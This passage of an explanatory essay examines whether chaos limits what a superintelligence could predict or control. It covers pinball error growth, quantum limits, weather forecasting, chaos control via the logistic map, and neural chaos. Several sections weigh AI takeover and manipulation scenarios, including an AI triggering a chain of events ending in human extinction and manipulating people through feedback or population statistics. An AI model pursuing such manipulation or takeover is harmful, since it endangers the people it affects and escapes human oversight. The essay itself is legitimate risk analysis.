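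δ′ = 2Lδ / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) δ = 5δ

The error grows at least fivefold per bounce, and faster when the ball only grazes a disk, so after n bounces it is at least 5ⁿδ. An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across, and 5¹² is about 244 million, so an atom-sized error grows to at least 2.4 centimetres in 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one path leads to the centre of the next disk, the other misses it.

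The table shows how many bounces it takes for different initial errors to reach 2 centimetres, assuming exactly fivefold growth.

| Initial error | Comparable to | Bounces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | The thickness of a coin | 1.9 |
| 0.1 mm | The width of a hair | 3.3 |
| 0.001 mm | A bacterium | 6.2 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ m | An atom | 11.9 |
| 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ m | The quantum limit for a billiard ball | 20.9 |

Each tenfold improvement in measurement adds 1.4 bounces to the forecast, so a millionfold improvement, which would shrink the measurement error from the width of a hair to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine.

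### How small can an error be?

Heisenberg's uncertainty principle allows the steel ball to be placed much more precisely than the width of an atom, which Heninger gives as the limit. Under the principle, the more precisely an object's position is fixed, the less precisely its momentum can be. But a heavy object can have an uncertain momentum and still have an almost exact velocity.

Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculate this limit for a 160-gram billiard ball that rolls one metre between collisions at one metre per second. The smallest possible uncertainty in where it strikes the next ball is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, or one two-millionth the width of an atom. A pinball weighs about half as much, which makes little difference. If quantum mechanics were the only limit, a forecast could therefore reach about 21 bounces instead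 of 12.

In practice, vibrating atoms in the disks and collisions with air molecules would probably ruin the forecast sooner, so Heninger's figure of 12 is a rough estimate. His main point still holds, because even measuring two million times more precisely than the width of an atom would add only nine bounces.

Albrecht and Phillips also estimate how many collisions it takes for quantum uncertainty to grow as large as the colliding objects. They get 8 for billiard balls and 25 for bumper cars. For molecules of air or water, the uncertainty grows that large within the first collision.

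Even a superintelligence that solved the quantum equations could not predict where the ball will be. It could calculate only the probability of finding the ball in each place. Heninger explains that the ball's wave function, which gives these probabilities, spreads at the same rate as the error in the ordinary calculation. After a dozen or so bounces, it covers most of the table.

### What greater intelligence could improve

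A more intelligent forecaster could reduce much of the error in today's forecasts. It could write more accurate equations, extract more information from the same observations and use computers more efficiently. It could also make better choices about what to measure, for example by sending aircraft to the places where a small error would most harm the forecast. But it could not change how fast errors grow in an atmosphere that it only observes, or remove the random motion of air molecules.

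Simulations with ECMWF's model suggest that cutting errors in the starting conditions to a tenth of today's level would extend detailed weather forecasts by three to five days, and that further cuts would probably add little.

Heninger and Johnson say that weather simulations do worse than historical averages after about ten days. That is roughly right for a single run, but an ensemble outperforms the averages for longer. A superintelligence might also improve forecasts of monthly averages, where much of the remaining error comes from imperfect models. Detailed forecasts of planetary orbits can reach tens of millions of years ahead.

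### A limit on prediction is not a limit on skill

Some people are much better at pinball than others, even if nobody can predict more than 12 bounces. Heninger attributes this to experts avoiding the chaotic parts of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a high-scoring ramp that returns it to the flippers, and repeat the shot.

Critics reply that this contradicts step 5 of the argument. Experts score well without predicting the chaotic motion, so the highest possible score can't be inferred from the 12-bounce limit. The conclusion would be the same if the limit were 120 bounces. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) accepts that a machine could outplay people through faster reactions or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the table.

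The same reasoning applies outside games. A capable planner looks for plans that work however the unpredictable details turn out. Nobody can predict a year ahead which day a hurricane will strike a town, but planners who know only the climatology of hurricanes can still stop people from building on the lowest ground.

Even where detailed prediction matters, the limit on forecasting may be far above human ability. Chaos limits people too, and they have still developed vaccines and travelled to the Moon. Showing that a superintelligence would have little advantage would require showing that people have already found most of the useful regularities in the world, and chaos theory provides no evidence that they have.

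AI Impacts largely agrees. It thinks Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman are probably wrong to claim that people aided by specialised AI could compete with a superintelligence. Barak and Edelman argue that intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones, and cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts points out that the leaders may have been chosen partly for other qualities, such as charisma. It adds that people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and that intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos.

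The argument does rule out plans that require predicting a long chain of events through many chaotic systems. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, which starts a chain of events that ends in human extinction. No intelligence could foresee that chain. The story becomes more plausible if the AI can keep watching and intervening, since it then needs to predict only as far as its next chance to act.

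### Controlling chaos with small corrections

In the pinball example, suppose a camera measures the ball's path to within 0.1 millimetres. A forecast from one measurement fails after about three bounces. But if a machine measured the path before every bounce and nudged the ball back on course, the error would grow to only about half a millimetre between corrections. The laws of physics would allow such a machine to keep the ball among the disks indefinitely.

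Chaotic systems can often be controlled with very small nudges. A chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many unstable repeating cycles, and the system passes close to each one from time to time before drifting away. In the method Ott, Grebogi and Yorke described in *Controlling Chaos* (1990), the controller waits until the system comes close to a useful cycle, then makes small changes to an adjustable parameter to keep it there.

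Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, explain the method with the logistic map, x → rx(1 − x). With r = 3.8 the map is chaotic, but it has a fixed point at x* = 0.7368, which the map takes to itself. Near this point, each step multiplies a small deviation by −1.8, so x moves away in widening swings from one side to the other. The controller measures x and changes r for one step by

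Δr = r(2x* − 1)(x − x*) / (x*(1 − x*)) ≈ 9.28 (x − x*)

This change cancels the expected deviation, so the next value lands almost exactly on x*. The table starts at 0.7400, with and without control.

| Step | x without control | x with control | r used for the next controlled step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7400 | 0.7400 | 3.8293 |
| 1 | 0.7311 | 0.7368 | 3.7992 |
| 2 | 0.7470 | 0.7368 | 3.8000 |
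| 4 | 0.7692 | 0.7368 | 3.8000 |
| 6 | 0.8341 | 0.7368 | 3.8000 |
| 8 | 0.9475 | 0.7368 | 3.8000 |

The largest correction changes r by less than one per cent, and later ones are much smaller. The controller never forecasts more than one step ahead, and it can work with imperfect measurements. If a reading of x is wrong by 0.001, the next value misses x* by about 0.0018, and the controller can correct again after the next reading. Without correction, an error of 0.001 that grew 1.8-fold per step would exceed 0.1 after eight steps.

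Control also makes the distant future predictable. Nobody can forecast the uncontrolled map's value a thousand steps ahead from a realistic measurement, but with control the value will still be close to 0.7368.

The controller has to wait until x comes close to the fixed point. If it may change r by at most 0.05, x has to come within about 0.0054 of that point, which would take about 90 steps on average if the values of x were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Halving the permitted change doubles the wait. Boccaletti and colleagues note that *targeting*, which uses earlier nudges to steer the system towards the desired region, can shorten the wait by orders of magnitude.

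Ott and colleagues point out that chaos can be an advantage here, because the controller can choose among many different cycles and switch between them. If a system instead repeats the same stable cycle, small changes to a parameter alter that cycle only slightly. The controller doesn't need the chaotic system's equations, because a record of one measured quantity can be enough to locate a cycle and learn how the system behaves nearby.

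The method has worked in real systems. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) lists a magnetoelastic ribbon, an electronic circuit, a laser, a loop of convecting fluid and a chemical reaction. Lecture notes from the California Institute of Technology, also titled *Controlling Chaos*, describe a related experiment on heart muscle, in which researchers used electrical pulses to make an irregular beat regular. Pulses at the expected interval did not work, so the researchers had to time each pulse by analyzing the preceding beats.

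### When control is unavailable

Feedback doesn't help a forecaster who can only observe, such as an astronomer who wants to know where Mercury will be in 200 million years but cannot keep adjusting its orbit. A controller also needs an adjustable parameter that affects the direction in which errors grow. According to the Caltech notes, one parameter can be enough even when errors grow in several directions, but only if it influences all of them.

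The controller has to act before the error becomes too large to correct. In *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) consider systems that change at least as fast as the equipment can measure and correct them. They calculate each correction one or more cycles in advance. That requires a longer forecast, so chaos again limits how much delay the controller can tolerate.

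Noise can also break control. In simulations by Ott and colleagues, noise occasionally knocked the system off the chosen cycle, and it then wandered chaotically until it happened to return. Weaker noise made these escapes less frequent. *Noise-induced failures of chaos stabilization* examines such escapes in the logistic map when the noise is so weak that they are very rare. The method fails if the noise regularly exceeds what the permitted corrections can cancel.

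*Controlling Hamiltonian chaos* explains that the original method does not apply directly to Hamiltonian systems, which include mechanical systems without friction, and gives an extended version that does. Systems that vary from place to place, such as turbulent fluids, are harder to control. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues described controlling patterns in such systems as an open question.

AI Impacts cites cloud seeding as evidence that people can partly control the weather, and says that controlling it would require daily adjustments as uncertainty grew. But making one cloud produce rain is much easier than steering the atmosphere. The laboratory successes don't show that small nudges could control the weather, because they mostly involved systems with a few important variables, while errors in the atmosphere can grow in a great many places at once.

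### Are people chaotic?

Heninger and Johnson apply their argument to people. If chaos in the brain amplifies molecular noise, some human behaviour may be unpredictable even to a superintelligence. That unpredictability might make people harder to manipulate. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects the evidence, much of it from a 2003 review and from experiments in the 1980s and 1990s.

The evidence is clearest for small parts of the nervous system. In a standard model of a squid's nerve fibre, the electrical signals can be steady, periodic or chaotic. Experiments on the real fibre showed similar behaviour, though some of the stimulation was far from natural. In a group of connected neurons from a guinea pig, uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

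In experiments on salamanders and people, the retina's response to a flashing light moved toward chaos in stages as the flash rate rose. Below nine flashes a second, the retina responded to every flash in the same way. Above nine, the responses alternated between two patterns. Above 12, the pattern repeated every four flashes, and above 15 the response became chaotic.

The evidence for chaos in the whole brain is weaker. Electrodes on the scalp record the combined activity of millions of neurons, and researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos, because some kinds of random noise look much like it. AI Impacts considers the evidence for chaos much clearer during epileptic seizures, with uncertainty doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

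AI Impacts concludes from such figures that even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second, but this treats the growth time as the forecast horizon. If uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, an error one millionth the size of normal brain activity takes 20 doublings, or 6 to 10 seconds, to reach full size. With the guinea-pig figure, it takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. The horizon could be longer or shorter than a second, but a detailed forecast of every neuron would soon fail either way.

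That matters less for predicting behaviour. What a person says or does is an observable, and many different states of the brain's neurons can produce the same action. In the retina experiment, people whose retinas were responding chaotically reported that the light was flickering. A commuter who catches the same train every weekday will probably catch it next Tuesday, even if some of the neurons involved are chaotic. AI Impacts accepts that much behaviour is predictable, because some brain processes are not chaotic and others have stable statistics.

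Molecular noise could still affect some actions. Albrecht and Phillips estimate that random changes in nerve cells alter the timing of a movement by about a millisecond. They calculate that this changes a coin toss by about half a turn, enough to decide between heads and tails. But their coin spins more than 600 times a second, far faster than in an ordinary toss. At 40 turns a second, the same timing error would change the toss by only about 0.03 of a turn. Even in their example, the noise affects how the coin lands, not the decision to toss it.

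Few of the experiments that AI Impacts cites measured decisions, so they don't establish how often neural chaos changes what a person chooses. It could change the choice when someone is almost evenly divided between two options. Over longer periods, chance events in a person's surroundings also limit prediction, even if the brain amplifies no noise.

AI Impacts argues that nobody could completely control a brain if it amplified molecular noise at every scale, because the controller would need to make precise, microscopic corrections inside it more than once a second. But persuasion doesn't require complete control. A salesperson can use feedback by watching a customer's reaction and changing the pitch. Someone who wants to influence a large population can also rely on statistics. If each of a million people independently has a 5 per cent chance of responding to a message, about 50,000 will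 respond, with a typical error of about 220, even if nobody can predict which people will.

Chaos may therefore prevent a superintelligence from planning exactly what one person will do far in advance, but it is weak evidence that people would be hard to manipulate. AI Impacts suggested that studying the most effective brainwashing people have achieved would test this more directly, but it had not done that study.
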